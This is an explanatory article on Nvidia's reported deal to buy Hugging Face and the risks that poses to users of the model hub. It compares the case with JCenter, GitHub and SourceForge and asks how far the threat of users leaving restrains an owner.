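In November 2026 the technology blogger Da7em urged people on X to save the open models they cared about, predicting that Hugging Face would shut down if Huang lost his job. Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!" Qazinform reports that Da7em recommended several models and suggested keeping 4-bit versions to save space. Two of them, Ornith 9B and Qwen3.8-27B, would together take up about 18 gigabytes in 4-bit form, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

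Huang resigned within days and Hugging Face stayed open. That disproves the prediction as Da7em made it, but it is little evidence about Nvidia, which did not own the hub and could not have closed it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies' schedule for the deal had not changed.

Closure is probably the least likely danger, since Nvidia would be discarding a site it had just bought for $12.93 billion. Saving a few models is still sensible, because publishers and hubs remove them for ordinary reasons. Saved copies help only if they include the models a user needs, so copies of Qwen would not have helped anyone who relied on the image models that Yntec took offline in the 2024 storage protest.

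### What happened when other hosts changed

The closest precedent for a closure is JCenter, which hosted code libraries for Java and Android. For years Android Studio, Google's tool for writing apps, fetched libraries from JCenter by default. In February 2021 its owner, JFrog, announced that it would stop accepting new files within weeks and stop serving old ones a year later. Developers objected that many old projects still fetched libraries from it. By the end of April JFrog had agreed to keep the existing files available indefinitely, and since August 2024 it has redirected requests to Maven Central, the main Java registry.

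Active projects could move to Maven Central, which was already running and well known. Unmaintained libraries were harder to move because only their absent authors could publish them properly elsewhere. A model hub has many more unmaintained uploads, such as models that students upload for a thesis and have usually finished with by the time anyone else needs them.

Microsoft's purchase of GitHub shows how users may respond when only a hub's owner changes. When news of the deal broke in June 2018, the rival host GitLab said it was importing ten times its usual daily number of projects. GitHub then had about 28 million developers, and it now has more than six times as many. The protest against the purchase failed partly because moving was inconvenient and partly because Microsoft gave most users no strong reason to leave, so its failure does not show that they were trapped.

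SourceForge gave its users a reason to leave in 2013, when it began bundling advertising software with some downloads. GIMP's developers left that November. A new owner ended the practice in early 2016, but GitHub had long since become the main host. The threat of losing users had not stopped SourceForge from trying to make money at their expense, although it did lose many of them. Those users had a better site to go to, which Hugging Face users do not have yet.

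### How much the threat restrains an owner

A user will move if the harm from staying is likely to exceed the cost of leaving. For the company with 200 programs, leaving cost $10,000. If the hub introduced a $5,000 yearly charge for downloads, moving would pay for itself in two years. If a change of default provider cost the company an extra $500 a year, moving would take twenty years to pay for itself, so staying would make sense.

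Quiet favouritism is even harder to punish, because it most hurts people Nvidia would not mind losing, such as AMD's customers. AMD could leave in protest, but few users would follow.

A few dozen large laboratories could move most of the hub's traffic by publishing elsewhere, because 1% of models account for nearly all downloads. Many could do it in an afternoon, and Alibaba already publishes Qwen on ModelScope. The threat of leaving should therefore strongly deter obvious abuses, such as closing the hub, charging everyone for downloads or banning a major laboratory's models. It would only weakly deter small changes to rankings, routing and software support, and it gives almost no protection to small publishers, who would lose their audience by moving alone.

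A funded rival hub would make users' threat to leave more credible. In *Nvidia's $12.9 Billion Hugging Face Bet Comes With One Huge Risk*, Lange (2026) expects AMD, Intel and the big cloud companies to pay for one as soon as Nvidia tilts a hosting policy in its own favour. If Nvidia neglected the hub gradually instead, they might never have an obvious moment to act. Lange suggests watching where Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek first release their next major models, whether a competing hub announces funding, and whether senior developers leave Hugging Face. These are sensible signs, but he expects them to settle the matter within two quarters, by about March 2027, and Nvidia may not own the hub by then.
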